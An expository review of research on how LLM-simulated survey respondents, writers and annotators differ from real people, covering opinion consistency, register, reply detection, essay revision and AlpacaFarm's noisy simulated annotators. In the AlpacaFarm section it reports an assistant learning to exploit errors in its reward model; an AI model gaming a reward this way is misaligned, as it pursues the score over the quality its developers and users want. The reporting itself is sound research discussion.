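*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, who answered 15 questions about attitudes. The real participants' answers had a correlation of 0.44 with the averages estimated for people with their attributes, which means the attributes explained about 19% of the variance. For the simulated answers, the correlation was 0.59 when Google's Gemini generated them and 0.55 when OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did. The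 simulated respondents were thus more typical of their profiles than real people are. Their answers had a correlation with the actual person's answers of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, while the best possible guess from the same attributes would have reached 0.44.

A model trained on an ideal, unfiltered sample of everything people think would still give uniform answers if researchers asked for its best guess about each person, so a low variance ratio is weak evidence that filtering reduced the variation. To match the real spread, the model has to answer "in favour" for 70% of the supporters and "against" for the rest, which makes it less accurate about individuals.

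### Opinions that follow the party line

Best guesses are only part of the explanation, however. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) avoided them for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, by drawing each answer at random in proportion to the probability the model gave it. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which doesn't reveal these probabilities. The personas stated a person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and came from three American surveys on subjects such as climate policy, abortion and federal spending.

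The table gives each statistic as a multiple of the human value. Two samples of real people never match perfectly, so the last column shows how much they differed.

| Statistic | Simulated, relative to human | One human sample, relative to another |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on different issues | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.98 to 1.08 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4 to 2.2 | 0.98 to 1.09 |
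| Standard deviation within a party | 0.41 to 0.91 | 1.00 to 1.04 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 2.5 to 7.6 | 1.01 to 1.20 |

This is the pattern in the example of the eight people. It also remained after Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers to match the human distribution on every question. In one survey, the correlations across issues were still 1.5 times the human value for Qwen and 2.4 times for Gemma.

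Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found much the same with more models. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitude questions. A single underlying scale accounted for a substantially larger share of the variation among simulated respondents than among real ones. The simulated respondents also lacked the weaker patterns that cut across the main one. Holding the persona's traits constant weakened the relationships between answers far more for the models than for humans. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated answers to 15 questions had about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for human answers.

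Political scientists call this kind of consistency *constraint*. Since Philip Converse's work in 1964, many have argued that it is weak in most citizens and strong mainly in those who follow politics closely. Bang and colleagues conclude that their simulated public answers like a population of ideologues. One possible reason is that people who care about politics write more about it, and so supply more of the text from which a model learns what a Republican thinks. A quality filter that favours news could add to the effect, but the imbalance would exist before any filtering, and these comparisons can't separate the two influences.

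The interview format may also contribute. If a model answers a whole questionnaire in one text, each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a conservative answer to the first question makes another conservative answer more likely. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that simulated correlations were stronger than the human ones in 98.2% of 738 comparisons, though the comparisons are not independent because many involve the same questions. GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme results in the table above and was the only model that answered all of a persona's questions at once. But a shared text can't be the only cause, because the two open models answered each question separately and their correlations across issues were still 1.6 to 3.2 times too strong.

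Simulated answers sometimes vary too little to measure a correlation. *Matching-LLM* (2024) compares simulated and human answers to 30 pairs of questions about values, trust and ethics. When the model had no past survey data to work from, the researchers could compute only 19 of the 30 correlations for the United States, because some answers were nearly constant.

### Taste in music

The errors are different outside politics. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a 2012 American survey that asked people which of 17 kinds of music they liked. The study simulated each of the survey's 9,249 respondents 60 times using three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1), for a total of 554,940 simulated respondents. The personas stated age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and whether the person lived in a city.

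The average strength of association between two genres, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.247 for the simulated respondents and 0.264 for the humans, so simulated people are not always too consistent. But the strong associations were between the wrong genres, and the average doesn't show that nearly all of the individual associations were wrong. Across the 136 pairs, the simulated and human values had a correlation of just 0.06. The association between blues and classic rock was 0.40 for the humans but 0.04 for the simulated respondents, while the one between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 for the humans but 0.61 for the simulated respondents.

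Many gaps between groups were larger in the simulation than in the human survey. Women in the human survey were about 11 percentage points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, other things equal, and the simulated gap was about 45 points larger. Women were also more likely than men to like country music, but this less stereotypical difference mostly disappeared in the simulation.

### Noise is not variety

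An obvious remedy is to make the answers more random. When a model generates text, a setting called *temperature* controls how closely it keeps to its most probable options. If the model gives option *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* it chooses that option with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and higher temperatures move them toward an even split.

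Raising the temperature brings the spread and correlations of simulated answers closer to those of real ones, but it also makes simulated people change their answers too often when asked again. In one of the surveys Bang and colleagues used, real people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and 8.1% of answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. With Qwen, the usual remedies (a higher temperature, longer backstories, or an instruction to hold mixed views) gave 14.9% to 18.1%. A researcher who used these personas to study how opinions change would find about twice as much change as there really is.

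Because real people differ from each other in lasting ways, Bang and colleagues gave each persona a lasting level of interest in politics, a set of values, and a position on each issue relative to its own party, such as "noticeably more liberal" than most people who share its general politics. Personas with little interest in politics departed from the party line more often. The researchers chose these traits at random and then adjusted the answers to match published totals for each party. Among methods compared at the same level of consistency, theirs had the smallest errors in correlation in all six tests with the open models, but these errors were still larger than those between two samples of real people.

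The same models produced more varied responses when the prompt described more varied people. At least some of the missing variety was therefore due to the personas rather than to what the models had learned, so the filter hypothesis does not explain all of it.

### How the way of asking can produce either result

An earlier study, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), seems to contradict all of this. It found that models' answers were too evenly spread. The researchers asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, without using personas. They labelled the options A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each letter as the next word.

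The researchers then repeated each question with the answers in different orders. All the models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A", the smaller ones very strongly. To remove this effect, they averaged each model's answers over the orders. For base models, the averages were close to an even split on every question, whether or not real people are evenly divided. Post-trained models varied more, but remained closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its averages were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

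Suppose, for example, that a model ignores the question and always picks "A". One of the census questions asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. If "Yes" is always option A, the model answers "Yes" every time, and its answers have no variance. If the researcher swaps the options half of the time, the model answers "Yes" 50% of the time, which gives the largest variance a yes-or-no question allows. Most real respondents answer "No", and their variance falls between these extremes. The same model can therefore show too little variation or too much, depending on how the options are ordered, and neither result contains any information about births.

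People are also sensitive to the order and wording of questions, so a simulation that shows such effects can still be realistic. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models have the same response biases as humans and, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, found that the models' biases are generally not human-like. For example, survey respondents tend to favour options near the start of a list, whereas these models favoured the letter "A" even when it appeared later in the list.

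The absence of personas matters too. When a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% in reply to a single prompt, no 60 people out of 100 have said yes. The figure describes uncertainty about one answer, and how much variety it turns into depends on how the researcher reads it. The following table applies the temperature formula to a model that gives 60% to "Yes" and 40% to "No" for every persona:

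| How the researcher gets an answer | Share answering "Yes" | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Draw at temperature 3 | 53% | 0.25 |
| Draw at temperature 1 | 60% | 0.24 |
| Draw at temperature 0.3 | 79% | 0.16 |
| Take the most probable answer | 100% | 0 |

Bafna and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which probably accounts for some of the sameness they found. Ma and colleagues used 1.0, and Peng and colleagues used 0.7 by default. None of the rows contains a lasting difference between personas, since every persona has the same probabilities.

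The 2023 results and the recent ones are therefore compatible. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how a model divides its probability among the possible answers when it isn't told whom to simulate, while the recent studies mostly measured how much answers differ between personas. The models also differ. Most of the 43 in the 2023 study were small by today's standards, and several of the smaller ones may have been unable to handle multiple-choice questions.

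Near-even answers also make it hard to tell whose opinions a model reflects, because they will look most like the answers of whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, among the income, ideology and religion groups in the same surveys, these groups' answers were closest to an even split. The match may therefore reflect how evenly those groups are divided rather than anything about the training text.

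### Do the errors lean toward educated Western people?

If filters that favour educated, Western writers caused most of the errors, simulations should be most accurate for people like those writers, and everyone else's simulated answers should shift toward theirs. Social scientists call the populations that dominate their research WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and some apply the term to language models.

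Several results fit this prediction. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) reports that models predicted answers to American surveys better than answers to Chilean ones, even after accounting for social and demographic differences, and attributes this to training data centred on the United States. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 American answers to the World Values Survey. Adding a persona did not clearly improve the results overall, and it made them worse mainly on a few questions and for under-represented groups.

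These results are weaker evidence for filtering than they appear. There may have been much less text about Chile than about the United States to collect, which would have the same effect without a filter. The education result may have arisen because Peng and colleagues' twins stay close to the answers the model gives without a persona, which makes them accurate for anyone whose opinions are near those answers. The twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, as one would expect if accuracy depended partly on having unremarkable opinions.

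The music study points the other way. Ma and colleagues took all the genres that either a real person or their simulation liked, and measured error as the share that only one of them liked. Simulations had more error for white people than for others, for richer people than for poorer ones, for people with more education, and for women. Of these four results, only the one for women is in the direction that a shortage of training text would predict. For popular genres alone, the simulations were better for white people. All the personal characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation in the error.

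The most noticeable error was that simulated people liked too many genres. Real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, while simulated ones liked between 40% and 46%, depending on the model. Gospel was liked by 26% of real respondents and by 76% to 89% of simulated ones, and every model overestimated country and bluegrass by at least 30 points. The excess was smaller for classical music, which 28% of real respondents and around 50% of simulated ones liked, and opera stayed within five points of the human figure. A lean toward educated taste would probably have produced the largest excesses for those two genres. The only genres that all three models underestimated were reggae, Latin music, and Asian, African or Middle Eastern music. This looks like a Western lean, but the shortfalls were all below 10 points, while the excesses reached 64.

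A general tendency to say yes would explain the excess better than a preference for any group's taste. All three models are post-trained assistants, so the tendency may come from training them to be agreeable, though the study doesn't test this. Other errors also seem to have little to do with a particular class of writer. Peng and colleagues' twins were more trusting of other people than the humans they simulated, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and nearly perfect on questions with a correct answer. The Baltimore simulation predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56%. People who have never heard of Homeland don't write about it, so web text doesn't reflect their ignorance, however developers filter it.

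Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case against a consistent lean. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, they found that models' answers on each topic had a strong bias and little variance, but the bias changed from one topic to the next in an apparently random way. In the preprint, they describe the answers to each question as covering only a small region of social space, and a different region each time. They call this pattern *machine bias* and distinguish it from two common views, that models represent the population reasonably well and that models have a *social bias*, consistently giving the opinions of certain groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* cites a similar finding by Ceron and colleagues (2024), who saw most models favour particular policies but found insufficient evidence of a consistent ideology behind them.

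Machine bias is hard to reconcile with a filter that favours the same kind of author on every subject. It is easier to reconcile with Gururangan and colleagues' finding that the GPT-3 filter's scores for school newspapers depended more on an article's subject than on the school's location. Such a filter might take most of its text about elections from news sites and most of its text about food from a different group of writers. The model would then learn from different people's opinions on each topic, and its errors would look random to anyone searching for a single favoured group. Post-training or quirks of wording could produce the same irregular pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give the same survey to models that differ only in how their developers filtered the corpus.

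## Do simulated writers sound more formal and standard than real people?

Unlike survey answers, simulated posts and essays have a register, and the filter hypothesis predicts fairly directly that simulated posts should read more like a textbook than real posts do. Several common filters favour text that explains things, and the rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave slightly lower scores to student articles that used "I" or "you". The prediction assumes that these preferences carry over to a model's output.

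### Measuring register

Here are two invented posts about the same parking charge. Each has 42 words.

> Has anyone seen what they want to charge on Main Street? I parked there yesterday and I couldn't believe it. Two dollars an hour! My wife works at the bakery, so she'll pay it every day. I think they've lost their minds.

> The introduction of parking charges on Main Street has raised significant concerns among local residents. The new hourly rate places a considerable burden on staff at small shops, making daily commutes more expensive. Careful consideration of affordable alternatives would benefit the town.

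| Feature | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns (I, she, it, they) | 8 | 0 |
| Contractions | 3 | 0 |
| Adjectives | 0 | 10 |
| Nominalisations in -tion | 0 | 2 |
| Participial clauses | 0 | 1 |
| Letters per word | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Words per sentence | 8.4 | 14 |

A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "introduction" from "introduce". The participial clause is "making daily commutes more expensive". Both writers oppose the charge, so a researcher who coded only their opinions would record the same answer for both.

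Single counts are unreliable in texts this short, and many of them rise and fall together. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 grammatical features in a range of English texts and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of related variables, to reduce them to six dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is

$$D = \sum_{i \in +} z_i - \sum_{j \in -} z_j,$$

where *z* is how far the text's rate of a feature lies from the average in a reference corpus, in standard deviations. The first sum covers the features typical of one end of the dimension, and the second covers those typical of the other. On Biber's first dimension, pronouns, contractions and verbs such as "think" move a text toward "involved" writing, while nouns and long words move it toward "informational" writing. The third dimension contrasts references that depend on the situation with explicit ones.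 In the first post, "there" and "yesterday" make sense only to a reader who knows where and when the writer posted it.

Another approach is to train a classifier on texts labelled as human or model-written and see how often it labels new texts correctly. If the two kinds are equally common, guessing gives 50%. High accuracy shows that the texts differ, but not necessarily in formality. For example, if people often used emojis and the model never did, a classifier could do well by checking for emojis alone.

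### Continuing someone else's text

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used Biber's dimensions to compare the writing of 16 models with that of human authors. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from BE21, a collection of contemporary British English that includes news, academic prose and several kinds of fiction, and compared its continuations with the human authors' own. Post-trained models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, so the researchers also instructed them to continue in the same manner and style. This is a good test of simulated writing because the model has a long sample of the voice it should imitate.

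Most models made the text more informational on Biber's first dimension and more explicit on his third. The shift on the third was the most consistent and often very large. Both shifts fit the idea that model writing is more formal. On the fifth dimension, however, most models wrote less abstractly than the human authors. Passive verbs count heavily toward abstraction in Biber's scheme and are common in academic writing, so on this measure the models moved away from the most formal register. They reproduced the amount of narrative well.

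Human authors also change style partway through a text. In this collection, the second parts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first parts. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. This makes the dimensions comparable, but the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a large value can indicate a shift that is certain but too small for a reader to notice.

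The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 matched human writing best, with an overall shift about the size of the difference between two parts of the same human text. Base models often did better than post-trained ones. Instructions also affected style. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received the long instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short instruction.

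Models sometimes exaggerated a style instead of making it neutral. In one example, a memoirist recalls using the word "hope" as a kind of apology. GPT-4.5's continuation uses the phrase "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and many descriptive adjectives, whereas Llama's stays close to the original's plain tone.

The shifts were much larger when the researchers repeated the test in Czech. The best model's overall shift in Czech was about as large as the worst model's in English. The Czech scheme has eight dimensions instead of six, which raises the total somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. As with the Chilean survey answers, the cause could simply be a shortage of text, since Czech is rare in training data compared with English.

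### Replies on social media

Social media posts are a harder test, since they are short, informal and full of conventions that differ between sites. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies as particular users of X and Reddit's politics forum, and as clusters of similar Bluesky accounts. Eight of the models were small, and the ninth had 70 billion parameters. The prompt included a description of the user or cluster that ChatGPT had written from a sample of their real replies.

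With this prompt, a classifier recognised at least 85% of replies correctly for every model and site. Pagan and colleagues then tried several ways of calibrating the models to the users:

- Adding the description of the user to a bare request made almost no difference, and for some models made the replies slightly easier to detect.
- Adding ten of the user's real replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points.
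- Adding relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Fine-tuning the model on real replies helped many post-trained models but made some base models easier to detect.

The best combinations mostly lowered detection accuracy to between 75% and 85% for the base models, which were the hardest to detect. Generating 20 replies and choosing the one that looked most human typically lowered it by another 5 to 10 points. No method lowered it to 50%, and the largest model did no better than the small ones. Descriptions had only a weak effect, which is a problem for silicon samples because a persona prompt usually contains only a description.

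The calibrated replies also said less of what the users had actually said. To measure this, the researchers used an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared two lists by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The typical similarity between a simulated reply and the real one fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit when the researchers switched to the configuration that was hardest to detect. The models had come closer to the users' style and moved further from their content.

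In Pagan and colleagues' study, average word length was the most important clue for distinguishing models from humans on all three sites after calibration. Word length is a measure of register, but the importance ranking doesn't show whether the models' words were longer or shorter, so it can't by itself confirm that they were too formal. The paper emphasises emotional tone as the difference that survived calibration. Categories such as "positive emotion" still separated some models from humans, and a toxicity score became a more important clue on X and Reddit. Hashtags and emojis, which had at first helped identify models on X, became much less important.

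Either corpus filtering or post-training could explain low toxicity in simulated replies, since developers often remove abusive text from training data and post-training also discourages abuse. Low toxicity therefore wouldn't distinguish between the two causes.

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, provide some evidence on how simulated writers differ from real people. They gave Qwen3 8B, a small open model, three posts about politics with a user's real replies, followed by a fourth post to answer. They tested the model in English and German, both as released and after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of the same task. Before fine-tuning, the model expressed positive emotion more often than the humans did and used conjunctions differently.

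Fine-tuning brought the replies closer to human ones on every set of features. In English, the similarity between the average part-of-speech profiles of human and simulated replies rose from 0.942 to 0.982. In German, the score on a measure of how the replies cluster by meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.97. A classifier trying to sort texts as human, prompted or fine-tuned still scored 0.73 in German and 0.70 in English, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.33. The fine-tuned and human replies were the hardest to tell apart.

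This agrees with Pagan and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning helped post-trained models most. A model that adopts a casual style after 5,000 examples presumably kept the capacity for it through filtering, whatever its default style is.

### Why readers and classifiers disagree

Human readers have been easier to convince that model text is human. Pagan and colleagues cite Bouleimen and colleagues' *Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which readers judged social media discussions written by models, as evidence that such text can pass for human. Argyle and colleagues' judges also could not tell GPT-3's word lists from human ones. Pagan and colleagues respond that readers overlook subtle cues, so this kind of test is easy to pass.

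A simple calculation shows how both results can be right. Suppose human and simulated posts differ on *k* unrelated features, each normally distributed and each shifted by *d* standard deviations. The best possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{k}}{2}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one feature and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the accuracy is 55%, which a reader would hardly notice. With 30 such features it is 75%. A classifier can add up thirty small differences, and most readers can't.

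The right test depends on the simulation's purpose. A thread that readers find convincing may be enough for a researcher studying how people react to discussions. But in a study of how people write, small, consistent differences from real people's writing will bias the result, however natural each post sounds.

### News reports

News tests a different prediction, since journalists already write edited, standard English. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. It used base models from 2023 and newer post-trained models, which it labels 2025. It analysed all the texts with the English Resource Grammar, a program that contains explicit rules for well-formed English sentences.

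| | Average sentence length (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Sentence fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| 2023 models | 18.2 to 19.4 | 35% to 39% | 10% to 13% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| 2025 models | 25.6 to 29.9 | 1% to 4% | 2% |

The journalists' writing barely changed between the two periods, while the newer models almost stopped writing short sentences. The newer models also used more adjectives and participial clauses, such as "killing all on board", than the journalists, who used more names, measurements and reporting verbs such as "said". The 2023 models used more personal pronouns than the newer ones.

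To measure variety, Gude and colleagues used the Shannon index,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of each grammatical construction. It is 0 if a writer uses only one construction and rises as use spreads evenly over more of them. The journalists had the most varied syntax and the 2025 models the least. For types of word, classified by their grammatical behaviour, the 2023 models were more varied than the journalists, and the newer models were again less varied.

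The share of sentences that the grammar program can fully analyze is a rough measure of how standard the English is. It was 94.8% for the 2025 *New York Times* sentences and about 98% for those by the newer models. But roughly half of the newspaper sentences that failed seem to have exceeded the program's limits on time or memory, which has little to do with whether they were correct. The 2023 models also scored above the newspaper, at 96% to 98%, so regular syntax is not unique to the newer models.

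It is hard to tell what caused the change between the two groups, because the newer models differ in age, size and training data, have had post-training, and received a different prompt. The new prompt asked them to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences, which probably discourages fragments by itself. The researchers suggest that newer models avoid names and dates because their training discourages unsupported claims. A model given only a headline and three words lacks the details of the event, so it has to leave them out or invent them.

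The newer models wrote long, regular sentences with plenty of description and few specific details, a style closer to the second parking post than to a newspaper. The news results don't show a simple preference for the register of professional journalism, because models with that preference would have the least trouble imitating news.

### Essays that a model edits or helps to write

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on formality from people writing with a model's help. In the study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 had the model write a substantial part of the essay. Compared with essays by people without access, these essays had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. They were also more likely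 to stay neutral on the question, and their writers felt the essays were less in their own voice.

Access to the model was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it. People who handed over most of the writing may have had less to say about their own lives, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, with comments from an expert. The students' own revisions of these drafts typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and raised adjectives by 57% to 90%. Even when asked for minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The models' general revisions also contained more positive and negative emotional words, so impersonal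 writing is not necessarily unemotional.

These results show that assistants readily replace personal writing with impersonal writing. But a person who asks for an essay or a revision wants a good text, and the model writes in the way it was trained to treat as good. A simulated writer has to reproduce a person's voice, flaws included. GPT-4o mini was not asked to sound like the participant, so the 50% figure describes its default style and is a poor estimate of how far simulated people differ from real ones.

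### Whose admission essays do models write?

Register also varies with social background. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied essays by 59,723 applicants to the University of California from 2015 to 2017. They counted categories of words in each applicant's essays and trained classifiers to predict whether a parent had finished college, whether the applicant attended a private school, and whether the applicant's grades were above the median. They then applied the classifiers to essays that four models wrote in answer to the same questions.

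| | Parent with a degree | Private school | Grades at or below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human applicants (actual) | 51% | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 90% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 61% | 93% |
| Mistral Small | 74% | 84% | 61% |

The first two columns fit the idea that training text over-represents educated families. Gururangan and colleagues similarly found that the GPT-3 filter favoured school newspapers from places with more graduates. The third column fits this explanation less well, because essays from three of the four models resembled those of students with weaker grades. Those models were therefore not simply writing like the most successful applicants.

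The classifiers may also be unreliable on model-written essays. They were not very accurate even on human essays, and they must assign one of two labels to every text, even one unlike any applicant's writing. If private-school applicants use slightly longer words than other applicants and a model uses much longer words than anyone, the classifier may label the model's essay "private school" with high confidence. The human row gives the applicants' actual backgrounds, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers made the same mistake with real people.

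Alvero and colleagues used no persona prompts, so their results describe how the models write by default, not how they simulate a particular applicant. They mention another study that added details such as parental education, ethnicity and gender to the prompt and found that this did not change similar results. If that holds more widely, a persona prompt may change what a simulated applicant writes about without changing the social class its style suggests.

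### Do models all write the same thing?

Simulated writers could also be too alike in content. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as a request for a motto or a product description, and had each model they tested answer every request 50 times. They measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

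In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When plotted in two dimensions, the answers formed two visible groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarities look more dramatic than they are. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two people's answers to the same question in the same language will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a harder comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. They found such pairs in the original data in two ways, by using the embeddings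 and by having a language model label the ideas.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, as reported in *Artificial Hivemind* | not given | 61% |

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. The original pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The harder comparison may understate this gap because all of its answers come from models. If models phrase things similarly on a given topic, that shared style raises the baseline.

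The critics don't deny that models repeat themselves. When a language model labelled metaphors about time from 43 of the original models, 90% of the answers contained the river and only 3% involved weaving. The answers had one very common idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tried. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* makes more cautious claims on some of these points. It describes the two groups as regions in a two-dimensional plot, and the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

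Neither study asked the models to write as different people, so the similarity of the answers doesn't show how much fifty simulated people would differ. The critics tested a few changes of wording. Telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. This isn't a test of varied personas either, because all the answers under one wording shared the same instructions.

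A researcher would need to know how alike human answers are before calling the models' answers too alike. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, collecting answers to three requests from online workers. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and they left the results out.

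## Do simulated annotators judge as human annotators do?

A simulated annotator returns a label, so researchers can compare its work with people's more directly than they can compare two essays. But "judging as humans do" can mean at least three things:

- the model gives the answer that most human annotators give;
- simulated annotators disagree with each other as much as people do, and about the same things;
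- the model judges text equally well in different varieties of a language.

A model can match human annotators' majority labels without reproducing their disagreements or their treatment of dialects. If corpus filters removed the writing of particular groups, the model would presumably do worse mainly on disagreement and dialects, since most majority labels come from people whose writing the filters kept.

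### How a model can match every majority label

Suppose five people label ten posts as offensive or fine, and a model labels the same posts.

| Posts | Ana, Ben and Cleo | Dev and Eli | Majority | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (threats) | offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive |
| 3–6 (jokes about immigrants) | fine | offensive | fine | fine |
| 7–10 (holiday photos) | fine | fine | fine | fine |

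The model matches the majority on all ten posts, but it agrees with Dev and Eli on only six. A researcher who looked only at average agreement could easily miss this. Averaged over the five people, the model agrees with a human 84% of the time, while two humans agree with each other only 76% of the time. Because the model always sides with the majority, it can seem to judge more like a human annotator than another human does.

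Dev and Eli consistently apply a stricter standard, so they aren't being careless. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites Davani and colleagues (2022), who showed that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators. A developer who keeps only the majority label loses Dev and Eli's standard, even if every annotator is human.

### AlpacaFarm's random flips

Dubois and colleagues ran into the problem of excessive agreement in 2023 while building the simulated annotators of AlpacaFarm. They compared each annotator's choices between two responses with the majority vote of three crowdworkers. If only agreement mattered, one good prompt would have been enough, because the best single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority 68% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker and 65% for the pool of 13 simulated annotators. Guessing would match it 50% of the time.

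The researchers also measured how often a judgement differed from the majority of three others from the same source:

| Source | Judgements that differ from the majority |
|---|---|
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| 13 simulated annotators | 26% |
| Human annotators | 35% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of choices flipped | 43% |

The single prompt was far too consistent, which affected the experiments that AlpacaFarm was meant to replace. Developers often train a *reward model*, which learns to score answers as annotators would, and then train an assistant to earn high scores. With human labels, the assistant's answers improved for a while and then got worse, as it learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Labels from the 13 simulated annotators with flips produced the same pattern. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the answers did not get worse, so a developer would have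 wrongly concluded that it was safe to keep training.

Flips alone also seemed to produce the decline, although it was strongest when flips were combined with 13 annotators. The amount of disagreement may therefore matter more for this purpose than who disagrees. The full simulation ranked eleven systems almost exactly as human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

Random flips are a poor substitute for real disagreement, however. If a share *p* of annotators would choose the first response, and each choice flips with probability *f*, the new share is

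$$p' = f + (1 - 2f)\,p.$$

With *f* at 25%, every preference moves halfway toward an even split. A 60% majority becomes 55%, and a unanimous preference becomes 75%. The flips don't change which response wins on average, which is why Dubois and colleagues describe the noise as unbiased, but they add the most disagreement to the questions everybody agreed on.

The ten posts show what is lost. Suppose five copies of the model each flip 14% of their labels at random, which happens to give the right total disagreement.

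| | Five people | Five copies with flips |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagree, on average | 24% | 24% |
| "Offensive" labels for the threats | 100% | 86% |
| "Offensive" labels for the jokes | 40% | 14% |
| "Offensive" labels for the holiday photos | 0% | 14% |
| Agreement between Dev and Eli, or any two copies | 100% | 76% |

The simulated copies flag holiday photos as often as the jokes, and no two copies apply the same standard. The first row alone would suggest that the simulation had worked.

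The 13 simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm differ from each other in lasting ways, but only because they use different models and prompts. There is no particular reason to expect those differences to match the differences between Ana's and Dev's values.

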